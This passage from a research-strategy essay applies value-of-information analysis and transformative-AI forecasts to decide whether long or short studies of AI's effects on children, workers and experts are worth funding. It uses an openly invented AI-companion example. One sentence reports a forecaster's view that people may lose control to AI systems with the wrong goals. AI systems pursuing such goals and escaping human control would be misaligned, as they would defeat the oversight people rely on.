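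A decade-long study could show what happens next to the young people who were not hired. A graduate who would have become a programmer in 2024 may be a well-paid electrician by 2034, or may have gone from one temporary job to another. Neither study could have distinguished these outcomes, because in 2026 the graduate appears in either case as someone who is not a programmer.

### Which questions need years

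*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "longitudinal effects" for effects of AI that grow with prolonged use or appear only after it. It sorts these into four kinds: effects on feelings and relationships, on thinking, on beliefs, and on mental health. A funder also needs to sort questions by how long they take to answer, which often varies within a single kind. For example, losing an old skill and failing to learn a new one are both effects on thinking, but researchers can measure the first in months, while the second may take most of a decade.

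Mitchell and colleagues review trials that lasted three to 12 weeks. They explain that people drop out of long trials, and that participants may not behave naturally if they know researchers are reading their conversations. The short length of past trials is therefore weak evidence of how long effects take to appear. The times in the table below are rough judgements based on the studies above.

| Open question | Time needed | Reason |
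|---|---|---|
| Does a particular feature, such as a voice or hints before answers, change mood or learning? | Weeks to a school year | Researchers can assign the feature at random, and a test soon afterwards can detect the change |
| Does giving up AI make current users less lonely? | Weeks to months | Volunteers already have years of use behind them, so the trial only has to cover the time without AI |
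| Do chatbots gradually change what people believe? | Months to a year | The change builds up over many conversations, but researchers can assign the chatbot and question people repeatedly |
| Do experienced professionals lose skills when AI helps them? | Months to two years | Their earlier performance provides a baseline, and the Polish clinics saw a drop within three months |
| Are employers hiring fewer beginners? | One to two years | Payroll and hiring records already exist and grow every month |
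| Do people who miss out on exposed jobs earn less later? | About ten years | A gap in pay at 25 may close or widen by 35 |
| Do children who grow up with AI develop differently? | Ten years or more | The adult abilities in question do not exist yet |
| Do people who train with AI ever become experts who can work without it? | Five to ten years | Becoming an expert takes that long, and trainees have no earlier level of skill to compare with |
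| Does dependence on AI keep growing? | Several years | The change in any one year may be too small to detect |
| Do social norms change, such as whether people ask each other for help? | Years, perhaps decades | The change happens to whole communities, including people who don't use AI |

A school could find out within a year whether nine-year-olds who use a chatbot for writing produce worse essays without it. But a child who misses some practice at nine may make it up at ten, as children often do after a long illness. Or she may find writing hard, avoid it and get less practice every year. Children on either path could have the same scores at the end of the first year, so only later measurements would show which path is more common. A minister would want this information when deciding whether to offer AI tutors to young children.

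All the doctors in the colonoscopy study had learned to find adenomas before the AI arrived, so the study does not show that AI will leave the world without competent doctors, though it is sometimes treated as evidence of that. Those doctors might recover their skill after a few weeks of practice. A trainee who has always had the AI may never have had the skill, so researchers could not measure its decline. They would have to compare her with people who trained without AI and wait until both groups should be experts. Short trials on novices, like the one on software developers, can show that AI slows the first hour of learning, but not how skilled the learner eventually becomes, because a slower start may matter little over several years of training.

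Dependence that grows slowly is hard to detect in a short trial because the effect is still tiny when the trial ends. Suppose regular use of AI increases people's dependence by 0.05 standard deviations a year, compared with people who don't use it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. After four weeks the difference is about 0.004, so the trial would need more than a million people in each group. After five years it is 0.25, and 256 people in each group would be enough. A four-week trial that found no growth in dependence would therefore give no reassurance about growth at this rate. But if dependence grew ten times as fast, a study of a year or so would detect it, so it makes sense to run the shorter study first.

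Researchers can also save time by recruiting people who have already used AI for years. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily time spent on it made no difference. This fits the idea that dependence builds up over years. But people who signed up in 2022 differ from those who signed up in 2026. They may be keener on technology or have more solitary jobs, for example. The trial randomised who gave up AI but not who started using it early, so such differences could explain the result. Comparing long-standing and recent users is an inexpensive way to look for slow effects, but it cannot confirm them.

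Changes in social norms are the hardest to study, and more years of data may not be enough. When participants in the deactivation trial gave up AI, some turned to friends and colleagues, who were used to people asking them things. In a town where everyone has asked a chatbot for ten years, the same request might seem odd or even rude, and giving up AI for two weeks might make a person lonelier. A trial that randomises individuals cannot detect this, because both groups live in the same town. Randomising whole schools would help with norms among pupils, and could take as little as two or three years. For society at large, researchers would have to compare places that took up AI at different speeds. If the question is only whether the norm has changed, a repeated cross-sectional survey on whom people last turned to for help would be enough, and would cost much less than a cohort.

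## Calculating what a study's results would be worth

A decision record states which result would change a choice, but a funder comparing two studies also needs to know how much the better choice would be worth. Health economists estimate this with value-of-information analysis, usually to decide whether a treatment needs another trial. According to *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, the method suits any problem, medical or not, that people can state as a decision under uncertainty.

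### Three measures

ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, set up a task force to make the method easier to use. *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) introduces the measures for funders, and *Value of information analytical methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives the formulas. In the formulas, *d* is an option, *θ* is the facts nobody knows yet, and *U*(*d*, *θ*) is how good option *d* turns out to be if the facts are *θ*. E means the average over everything still unknown, weighted by probability, and max means choosing the best option.

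EVPI, the expected value of perfect information, is what it would be worth to remove all uncertainty about a decision:

EVPI = E[max *U*(*d*, *θ*)] − max E[*U*(*d*, *θ*)]

In the first term, the decision-maker learns the facts before choosing, while in the second she chooses now and keeps that option whatever the facts turn out to be. Fenwick and colleagues illustrate the difference with three treatments and five equally likely states of the world. The treatment with the best average gives 13 units of health per patient, although another treatment would be better in three of the five states, in most cases only slightly. A doctor who knew the true state would average 15 units, so EVPI is 2 units per patient.

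EVSI, the expected value of sample information, is what the imperfect results of a particular study would be worth:

EVSI = E[max E(*U*(*d*, *θ*) | *X*)] − max E[*U*(*d*, *θ*)]

Here *X* is the study's data, and the inner average uses the probabilities the decision-maker would hold after seeing *X*. EVSI is never higher than EVPI, and it is zero if no possible result would change the choice.

The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is the total value of a study's information minus the study's cost. Rothery and colleagues calculate the total value by multiplying the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for one person by the number of people whose treatment the result could affect while the information remains useful.

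Fenwick and colleagues recommend calculating EVPI first because it is the easiest of the three. If total EVPI is less than the cost of a study, the funder can stop, since no study could be worth that cost. If EVPI is higher, the funder still has to check that ENBS is above zero for the proposed study.

### A worked example

Suppose a legislature has to decide whether to allow or restrict AI companions for under-16s. It thinks there is a 0.3 chance that companions do lasting harm at that age. If they do, allowing them would cost society $1,000 million a year in treatment, lost earnings and unhappiness. If they are harmless, restricting them would cost $300 million a year in lost comfort, practice and sales. These numbers are invented.

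| | Companions are harmful (0.3) | Companions are harmless (0.7) | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $1,000 million | 0 | $300 million |
| Restrict | 0 | $300 million | $210 million |

Restricting AI companions is the better choice today, even though they are probably harmless. With perfect information, the legislature would always choose correctly and avoid any loss, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) equals the expected loss from restricting, which is $210 million a year.

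Now suppose a ten-year study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. The legislature can still err in two ways if it follows the study. There is a 6% chance (0.3 × 0.2) that companions are harmful and the study misses it, which adds $60 million to the expected loss. There is a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) that they are harmless and the study finds harm, which adds $42 million. The expected loss falls from $210 million to $102 million, so EVSI is $108 million a year.

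All of this value comes from the chance that the study finds no harm. A finding of harm would raise the legislature's estimate from 30% to 63%, and the restriction would stay. A finding of no harm would lower the estimate to just under 10%, and allowing companions would then have an expected loss of $97 million, compared with $271 million for keeping the restriction. The legislature should switch whenever its estimate drops below 23%, where the two options have the same expected loss.

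A two-year study that is right 65% of the time leaves an expected loss of $178.5 million, so its EVSI is $31.5 million a year. Raising its accuracy by 15 percentage points would more than triple that value. In this example, a study that is right with probability *q* has an EVSI of 510*q* − 300, in millions of dollars, which reaches zero at an accuracy of about 59%. Below that, the study would be worth nothing to the legislature, because even a reassuring result would leave the estimated chance of harm above 23% and the legislature would keep the restriction.

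Estimates of a study's accuracy have to account for bias as well as chance. Rothery and colleagues recommend that analysts simulate the missing data and measurement bias they expect. Lonely people tend to turn to chatbots more, so a cohort study that adjusted poorly for loneliness might find harm in 40% of the cases where there was none. If it still detected real harm 80% of the time, its EVSI would fall from $108 million to $66 million a year, and recruiting more teenagers would not make up the difference.

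### Adding delay

The standard calculation, the expected value of sample information (EVSI), treats a study's data as available immediately. In *Expected Net Present Value of Sample Information*, Hall, Edlin and colleagues (2012) accounted for the delay in a hypothetical trial of a breast cancer drug, which could not report until 388 women had relapsed or died. The standard EVSI was higher than the corrected value whenever the corrected value was positive. Eckermann and Willan found that accounting for time also favours smaller trials, because recruiting more people can take longer.

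With a decade-long study, the bigger danger is that the question may no longer matter when the results arrive. The closing rate, *h*, is the yearly chance that events overtake a question, so that an answer to it loses its value. For example, AI companions might disappear from the market, or transformative AI might arrive. The chance that the question is still open in year *t* is (1 − *h*)^*t*. A study that reports after *T* years is useful from year *T* + 1 onwards, so its total value is

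EVSI × [(1 − *h*)^(*T*+1) + (1 − *h*)^(*T*+2) + …] = EVSI × (1 − *h*)^(*T*+1) / *h*

The table below assumes that the ten-year study costs $60 million and the two-year study $10 million.

| Closing rate | Study | Total value | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ten-year | $339 million | $279 million |
| 10% | Two-year | $230 million | $220 million |
| 30% | Ten-year | $7 million | −$53 million |
| 30% | Two-year | $36 million | $26 million |

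At a closing rate of 10%, the question has a 31% chance of still being open in the first year the legislature could use the ten-year study. At 30%, the chance is 2%.

Before costs, the two studies are worth the same when 108(1 − *h*)^11 equals 31.5(1 − *h*)^3, which happens at a closing rate of about 14%. The ten-year study is worth more only at lower rates. Subtracting costs lowers the break-even rate to about 12%, because the ten-year study costs $50 million more.

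A funder who uses EVPI as a first check should also account for delay. At a closing rate of 30%, perfect information would be worth $490 million in total if it were available today, but only $14 million if it arrived after ten years. A ten-year study costing $60 million would pass the check using the first figure, but at that rate it could not be worth its cost, however accurate it was.

Health economists more often set a fixed horizon, after which they count no further benefit. Fenwick and colleagues report that published studies tend to use one year and then 10 to 20 years, without a clear justification. A ten-year horizon counted from the day of funding would make every ten-year study worthless. *The Half-Life of Truth* (Philips, Claxton and Palmer, 2008) describes such horizons as a stand-in for future changes in technology, prices and evidence, and argues for modelling those changes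 explicitly. A closing rate is a simple way to do this. It avoids the sudden cut-off but assumes that the risk of closing is the same every year. That would be wrong if, for example, a legislature had already scheduled a final vote for year six.

### What the example leaves out

Most public funders would discount later benefits, which the example doesn't do. At a discount rate of 3% a year and a closing rate of 10%, the ten-year study is worth $194 million and the two-year study $167 million. If the funder pays all the costs at the start, ENBS is $134 million for the ten-year study and $157 million for the two-year study, which puts the two-year study ahead. Discounting lowers the break-even closing rate after costs from 12% to about 9%.

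A second simplification is that the legislature always acts on the results. *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research* (Meltzer, Hoomans and colleagues, 2011) has a population formula with one term for how widely people put a result into practice and another for how long it stays useful. According to Meltzer and colleagues, analysts routinely ignore both terms and so overestimate the benefits of research.

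If legislatures act on only half of all results, each study's total value halves while its cost stays the same. At a closing rate of 10%, ENBS falls to $109 million for the ten-year study and $105 million for the two-year study. At 30%, the two-year study is still barely worth funding, with an ENBS of $8 million. The break-even point stays at 14% before costs are subtracted, but falls from 12% to about 10% once they are.

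Assuming that half of all results will be acted on may even be optimistic. The National Cancer Institute reports that nearly half of the phase 3 trials run by SWOG, a network of American cancer researchers, were associated with treatment guidelines or new drug approvals. Some of those guidelines might have appeared without the trials. Medicine also has committees that read new trials and update the guidelines, and few legislatures have anything similar for AI.

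The example also ignores that the study would have few teenagers with AI companions to observe while the restriction is in force. Medical regulators face the same problem with new drugs, and Fenwick and colleagues describe two ways around it. Under an "only in research" rule, patients can get the drug only by joining the study. Under "approval with research", everyone can get it while the study runs. A legislature could similarly exempt participants from the restriction, or researchers could recruit in states that have none. Allowing companions for everyone during the study would, on today's estimates, cost $90 million a year more than restricting them, so a few years of it would cancel out the study's value.

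The legislature in the example can also change its mind at no cost. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* considers irreversible decisions, and uses EVSI to estimate the value of waiting for more evidence before making them. A funder then asks whether that value exceeds the cost of the study and the delay. When a decision record lists a choice as hard to reverse, the same study is worth more if its results arrive before the choice than after it.

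Finally, the example counts only the benefit to one legislature. Meltzer and colleagues criticise the same limitation in analyses for NICE, which advises on which treatments the National Health Service in England should offer. Those analyses typically count only the UK's population of about 60 million, less than 1% of the world's. AI companies sell similar products in many countries, so a charity that cares about children everywhere could reasonably value the study much more than any one government would.

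### Whether the method changed what health funders paid for

The best-documented test took place at SWOG. Between February 2015 and December 2016, Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, estimated the value of nine proposed cancer trials. SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, then scored it again after seeing the estimate. Each estimate took less than a week instead of the usual several months, according to PCORI, the American research institute that paid for the pilot.

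The committee changed its scores for eight of the nine proposals, and seven of those scores got worse. It did not change any decision to approve or reject a proposal. But the new scores changed the proposals' ranking, so a committee with money for only three or four might have funded different trials.

It is also unclear whether the estimates themselves changed the scores. Carlson and colleagues found no association between a proposal's estimated value and the size or direction of the change in its score. The proposal with the highest estimate, about $16 billion, had the worst score beforehand and kept it. Two others with positive estimates dropped. With only nine proposals, the study could easily have missed a real association, but the committee clearly did not rank the proposals by their estimates.

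Researchers objected to what the calculation counted. Expensive drugs often pushed the estimates below zero, and the researchers felt punished for prices they did not set. They also complained that trials for rare cancers looked worse because fewer patients would benefit. The team responded by adding an estimate that left out treatment costs and another for the average patient. At the end, 42% of the committee members who answered the survey wanted to keep using the method, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed.

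Earlier British pilots had a similar outcome. Health economists tried the method on research priorities for the National Health Service and NICE. Carlson and colleagues report that the committees found the results "interesting and potentially useful", but that the results did not affect their decisions. Some members were unfamiliar with the method, and others doubted the models behind it. NICE's guidance recommended value-of-information analysis, but Meltzer and colleagues found only five appraisals that had used it when they searched NICE's reports.

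Meltzer and colleagues wrote their report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which wanted a quicker way to compare gaps in medical evidence. Their "minimal modelling" approach takes the uncertainty directly from an earlier trial, without a detailed model of the disease. They demonstrated it on an antibiotic for sinusitis and a drug for pancreatic cancer. We can learn little from these demonstrations about whether the approach would have changed which research the agency funded. SWOG's estimates came from a version of minimal modelling.

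The shortcut works best when the earlier trial measured everything that matters and followed patients until the treatments no longer made a difference. Such follow-up is feasible for sinusitis, which is over in weeks. Nobody has followed children with AI companions into adulthood, so a funder cannot use existing data to estimate the uncertainty about long-term effects. The shortcut would be more useful for shorter questions, such as whether giving hints before answers improves learning, where researchers already have trial results.

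The method has had more influence on some smaller choices. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, which covers research into how to run trials, now uses it to identify which ways of recruiting participants deserve further study. The threshold is the median value among existing recruitment methods, so half of them pass automatically. This relative threshold helps researchers choose between topics, but it cannot show that any topic is worth its cost.

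On this record, a funder shouldn't expect a calculation to settle an argument within a committee. Fenwick and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the method's use in real decisions was still limited, partly because the method is difficult. The SWOG committee also received its estimates too late, when it was already looking at finished proposals. A calculation made before researchers design a study could still change the study's length or size, and *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* suggests using one even earlier, to choose between a longitudinal cohort and a randomised trial.

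### When the inputs are guesses

One objection is that a funder can get any answer it likes by choosing the inputs. SWOG's experts had years of trial data and still struggled to estimate how uncertain they were about a treatment. For AI companions, the chance of harm, the two losses, the accuracy of the study and the closing rate would all be guesses. Multiplying them produces a figure, such as $339 million, that looks far more precise than the guesses behind it.

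Fenwick and colleagues recommend asking experts for a range of plausible values where data are scarce. Leaving out an input because nobody knows its value amounts to assuming the value is known exactly. A funder can then recalculate across the range and see which conclusions stay the same. The table below shows this for the chance of harm, with the example's other inputs unchanged.

| Chance of harm | Best choice today | EVSI per year, ten-year study | EVSI per year, two-year study | Break-even closing rate, before costs |
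|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Allow | $26 million | 0 | None: the ten-year study is always worth more |
| 20% | Allow | $112 million | $46 million | About 11% |
| 30% | Restrict | $108 million | $31.5 million | About 14% |
| 40% | Restrict | $64 million | 0 | None: the ten-year study is always worth more |

At a closing rate of 30%, the ten-year study does not cover its cost in any row. With a 30% chance of harm, both losses would have to be more than eight times as large for the study to cover its cost. A funder who is confident that the closing rate is that high can therefore turn the study down without settling how harmful AI companions are.

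The choice between the two studies is much less secure. If the chance of harm is 10% or 40%, the two-year study is worth nothing, because a result that is right only 65% of the time is too weak to change the legislature's mind. The 14% break-even point therefore depends on the legislature being fairly undecided at the start. A real study would report the size of an effect, and a surprisingly large one might persuade even a confident legislature, so the true value would be low rather than zero. Before spending $10 million on the two-year study, the funder could ask legislators how likely they think harm is and what evidence would change their vote.

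Break-even points also make disagreements easier to resolve. If the break-even point is a closing rate of 12%, two trustees who estimate the rate at 5% and 10% both have reason to choose the ten-year study. If their estimates are 5% and 25%, they know to investigate the closing rate next. A funder that publishes only a single ENBS hides whether the disagreement affects the choice, and makes it easier for a supporter of the study to pick a closing rate that favors it.

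Funders who avoid the calculation still rely on guesses about harm, accuracy and timing. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, note that funders mostly set priorities by expert consensus, which tends to lack transparency and can give special interests too much influence. The calculation at least lets outsiders see which guesses they disagree with. As Fenwick and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot include possibilities nobody has thought of. This is a serious limitation in a field that changes as fast as AI.

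### Using the method for AI strategy

Nobody appears to have published an EVSI for a long study of AI's effects on people, and applications to AI strategy in general are hard to find. One obstacle is the lack of a common unit for the benefits. Health economists can express most benefits in quality-adjusted life years, and many health systems have a rough idea of what they will pay for one. No similar price exists for a teenager's friendships or a radiologist's ability to catch an AI system's mistakes.

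A funder comparing two studies of the same decision can partly avoid this problem. If both losses in the example were ten times as large, both studies would be worth ten times as much, and the break-even point before costs would still be 14%. The ranking depends only on the ratio between the losses, so the legislature has to judge that wrongly allowing companions is about three times as bad as wrongly restricting them, but it doesn't have to put a dollar value on either mistake. Rothery and colleagues also allow analysts to count a single outcome, such as deaths avoided, but warn that the results are then hard to compare across different problems. A funder choosing between a study of AI companions and a study of expert skills would still have to judge how the losses at stake in one compare with those in the other.

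For decisions related to transformative AI, estimates of the losses might differ by a factor of a hundred or more. If the losses in the example were a hundred times as large, the studies' costs would hardly matter, and the break-even point after costs would rise from 12% back to about 14%. The funder would not need to argue about the budget but would still have to estimate the closing rate.

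## Judging whether results would arrive in time

In the AI companion example, the ten-year study is worth more than the two-year study after costs only if the closing rate is below about 12%. To estimate that rate, a funder needs to consider what could close the question and how soon. A company might withdraw the product, or sell a new version so different that findings about the old one no longer apply. The arrival of transformative AI could close the most questions at once, and forecasters disagree about its date by well over a decade.

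### Forecasts of transformative AI

A forecast helps here only if the forecaster says exactly what will happen. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2027. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the prediction gives no definition, so nobody will know how to grade it. A funder could not tell whether AGI's arrival, left undefined, would settle a question about schools or jobs.

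In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give much more specific forecasts for two events. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when an AI company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human team working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. In November 2026 they thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

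Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts were barely changing. They then read an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, largely because of AI. Under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of such an AI-driven speed-up by November had been less than 4%. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) reports that Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, so a better measurement could move the date again.

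The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could come in 2027. He argues from mathematics, where models struggled with high school competition problems in 2024 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. They have done best on well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check, and have shown little sign of inventing new theories. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want to know whether a training method works. Once AI does that research, he expects a great deal of progress in a single year.

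Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts this last step. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). The disagreement is about whether better AI can keep speeding up research when the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. If it can, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil finds the evidence for this too weak, and puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

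Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers evidence for Erdil's side. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI completes in messy, real research are much shorter than benchmark-based forecasts predicted, and at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October 2026. But Erdil has also changed his forecast since a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, when he put the full automation of remote work about 30 years away.

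The most careful definition of AGI is in a slightly older survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports an expert panel's answers from April and May. To count as AGI, a system on sale has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, while "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047.

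The panel probably underestimated how fast AI would improve. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. One model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The panel also answered months before the Millennium Prize result that helped change Patel's mind.

In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first "general AI system" was 8 November 2030. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus question, the system must, among other tests, pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it. A system could pass that test without replacing any teachers or radiologists.

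### Turning dates into closing rates

If the closing rate is the same every year and the question has an even chance of closing within *n* years, the rate is

*h* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*)

Patel's date of 2030 is about four years away, which gives a rate of 16% a year if 2030 is his median. He did not call it a median, and if he thinks arrival by then is 80% likely, his rate is 33%. Erdil's median of 2040 is about 14 years away, which gives 5%. The table converts the other forecasts in the same way, and assumes for now that each event would close the question when it happened.

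| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Yearly closing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | About 35% to 65% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Over 29% until 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | 16%, if 2030 is a median |
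| Metaculus | First general AI system | Median of November 2030 | 16% |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | Around 20% before 2029 | 11% until 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, as the panel defined it | About 40% by 2050 | 2% |

Whether the ten-year study in the example is worth funding depends on which forecaster is right. The break-even rate of 12% corresponds to an even chance of closing within 5.4 years, or by the spring of 2032. Patel's date is earlier than that and Erdil's is much later. At Patel's rate, the ten-year study has an expected net benefit (ENBS) of $39 million and the two-year study $107 million. At Erdil's rate, the ten-year study has an ENBS of $1,169 million and the two-year study $530 million. Above a rate of about 19%, which means an even chance of closing by early 2030, the ten-year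 study would not cover its cost.

Even one source's forecasts can change enough to reverse a funder's choice between a short study and a long one. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025. The median was June 2033 by late October 2025 and November 2030 by July 2026. The implied closing rate went from 13% to 9% and then to 15%, so a funder using the 12% break-even point would have preferred the short study, then the long one, then the short one again. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts by five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that no group's forecasts seemed especially reliable.

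A funder who cannot decide between Patel and Erdil should calculate each study's value under both forecasts and average the values. In the example, the long study comes out ahead if the funder gives Erdil's rate at least a 10% chance of being right and Patel's the rest. Choosing the long study loses $67 million in value if Patel is right, but choosing the short one loses about $640 million if Erdil is right, because the long study's answer would stay useful for another 20 years on average. Much of that benefit comes late, so discounting at 3% a year raises the required chance from 10% to 28%. The case for the long study weakens further if the funder also gives some weight to Lifland and colleagues' forecast, under which the study is worth almost nothing.

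### Would transformative AI close the question?

Suppose AI matches the best experts in every field in 2030. A study that began in 2026 would report in 2032 on tutors that no school still uses and jobs that no longer exist. If companies had stopped employing programmers, nobody would need to know whether junior programmers who missed out on a first job earn less at 35. Kokotajlo thinks that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control within a few years to AI systems with the wrong goals. Legislatures might then have no choices left to make.

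On the other hand, children would still take about 18 years to grow up, and parents would still have to decide how much of that time their children spend with AI. Some questions could matter more than they do now. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 68% of experts expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. In a later survey by the institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists expected rapid progress to lead to over a million fewer deaths and ten more years of life expectancy, but not to greater happiness. People with longer lives and more money would have good reason to ask how to live with AI.

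Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. A question about one product or occupation would probably stop mattering before the results arrived. A question about people, such as whether children who always get an answer before trying a problem stop trying, is more likely to still matter. Even that finding might not apply to a tutor far better than any human teacher, which might hold back answers at exactly the right times. Researchers can make their findings more likely to stay useful by recording what the AI did, such as whether it gave hints or answers, as well as which product the child used.

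A capable system may also take time to affect daily life. Thezvi points out that people use "timelines" for several different dates, including when a system first exists and when it has some impact in the physical world. A legislature cares about changes in homes, schools and workplaces. If those lagged three years behind Patel's date, the even chance would come in seven years instead of four, and the closing rate would be about 9%, which is below the break-even point. The lag might be much shorter, since ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users within a year of its release, though schools and hospitals usually take longer.

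A funder can adjust the annual closing rate for the chance that a question survives transformative AI. If transformative AI has a 50% chance of closing the question, Patel's 16% becomes about 8%. The rate reaches 12% only if that chance is about 75%. The funder also has to add ordinary causes, such as a company withdrawing its product. For a study of one chatbot, these could easily add more to the rate than transformative AI does. A product with an even chance of disappearing within three years has an annual closing rate of about 21% even without transformative AI.

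Of the five decisions discussed earlier, rules on AI companions seem the most likely to still matter after transformative AI arrives, and support for people entering AI-exposed jobs the least. AI tutors fall in between, because it is hard to know what schools would still want to teach. Evidence about experts who check AI, and about how fast to deploy systems that people depend on, would be most useful in the years before transformative AI. Afterwards, it would probably be too late to act on much of it. Those two decisions also best justify spending from an AI strategy budget, so studies that report in two years are a better use of that budget than studies that report in ten. An education ministry can wait longer for results.

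### Choices fixed before the results arrive

Sometimes a question still matters but nobody can act on the answer. Congress might pass a law on chatbots that blocks state rules and then leave it alone for 20 years. Or a generation of parents might become so used to AI companions that no politician would dare restrict them. Let *k* be the yearly chance that law or habit fixes a choice in this way. The chance that the choice is still free when a study reports is (1 − *k*)^*T*, so the study's total value becomes

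EVSI × (1 − *k*)^*T* × (1 − *h*)^(*T*+1) / *h*

The new factor stops at year *T* because the decision-maker can use the results from then on. If transformative AI would both settle the choice and make the question irrelevant, the funder should count it only in *h*.

If *k* is 5%, the ten-year study keeps 60% of its value and the two-year study keeps 90%. If *k* is 10%, the ten-year study keeps 35% and the two-year study 81%. At Erdil's closing rate of 5%, the two-year study is better when *k* exceeds about 9%. Even a funder who is quite sure that transformative AI is far off can have good reason to choose the short study.

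No data set measures *k* for AI policy, but a funder can estimate it from how often the legislature amends similar laws, whether the law has a review date and how many people already depend on the product. State chatbot laws probably have a low *k* now, because legislatures pass and revise them every year. The SAFE BOTs Act would raise *k* sharply by taking the choice away from the states. School contracts often have terms that make them easy to end, but a school may not feel free to end one if it no longer employs enough teachers to do without an AI tutor.

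### Smoking and social media

In October 1951, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill wrote to the doctors on the British medical register to ask about their smoking. About 40,000 gave usable replies. In 1954, Doll and Hill reported that deaths from lung cancer rose with the amount that doctors smoked. Their study, the British Doctors Study, produced its first results in under three years because many of its members had already smoked for decades, whereas nobody has yet used a chatbot for that long.

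Policy took much longer than the research. The Royal College of Physicians called for restrictions on tobacco advertising in 1962. Britain ended cigarette advertising on television in 1965, 11 years after the study's first results, and England did not ban smoking in enclosed public places until 2007. One reason for the delay was habit, since about four in five British men used tobacco in the late 1940s. The findings still kept their value. Cigarettes changed little enough that researchers could follow the same doctors for 50 years and show that lifelong smokers lost about ten years of life.

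The closing rate for smoking was therefore close to zero, so the results could keep their value even if the response was slow. AI research doesn't have that margin for delay. If a legislature took 11 years to act, as Britain did, each study in the example would lose more than two-thirds of its value at a closing rate of 10%. ENBS would be $46 million for the ten-year study and $62 million for the two-year study, so the ten-year study would no longer be the better choice. A funder comparing studies should count their benefits from when someone is likely to act, which may be years after publication.

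Legislators acted on social media before researchers agreed about its effects. The usual minimum age of 13 came from an American privacy law of 1998, not from research on child development. The law restricted the collection of data about children under 13, and platforms found it simplest to exclude them. That limit lasted for more than 20 years in most countries. In November 2024, Australia's parliament raised it to 16, about a week after the government introduced the bill. The new limit took effect in December 2025.

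Researchers still disagreed about whether social media was harming adolescents. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the evidence did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, and more than 140 academics and other experts signed a letter opposing the Australian plan. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others thought the evidence of harm was already strong enough to act on. A ten-year study that started in 2012, when smartphones were spreading among teenagers, would have produced results before the vote. One that started in 2016 would have finished too late for the vote, but its results could have informed the independent review that must take place within two years of the law taking effect.

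This history suggests that a constant *k* is too simple. The age limit stayed the same for two decades, then changed within days when politicians wanted it to. Studies are most useful if they have something to report at such moments, but nobody can predict ten years ahead when those will come. The limit of 13 also shows that a rule written quickly for another purpose can easily stay in force after evidence that would have improved it arrives. The same could happen with the chatbot laws of 2026, many of which are first drafts.

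### Acting now or waiting

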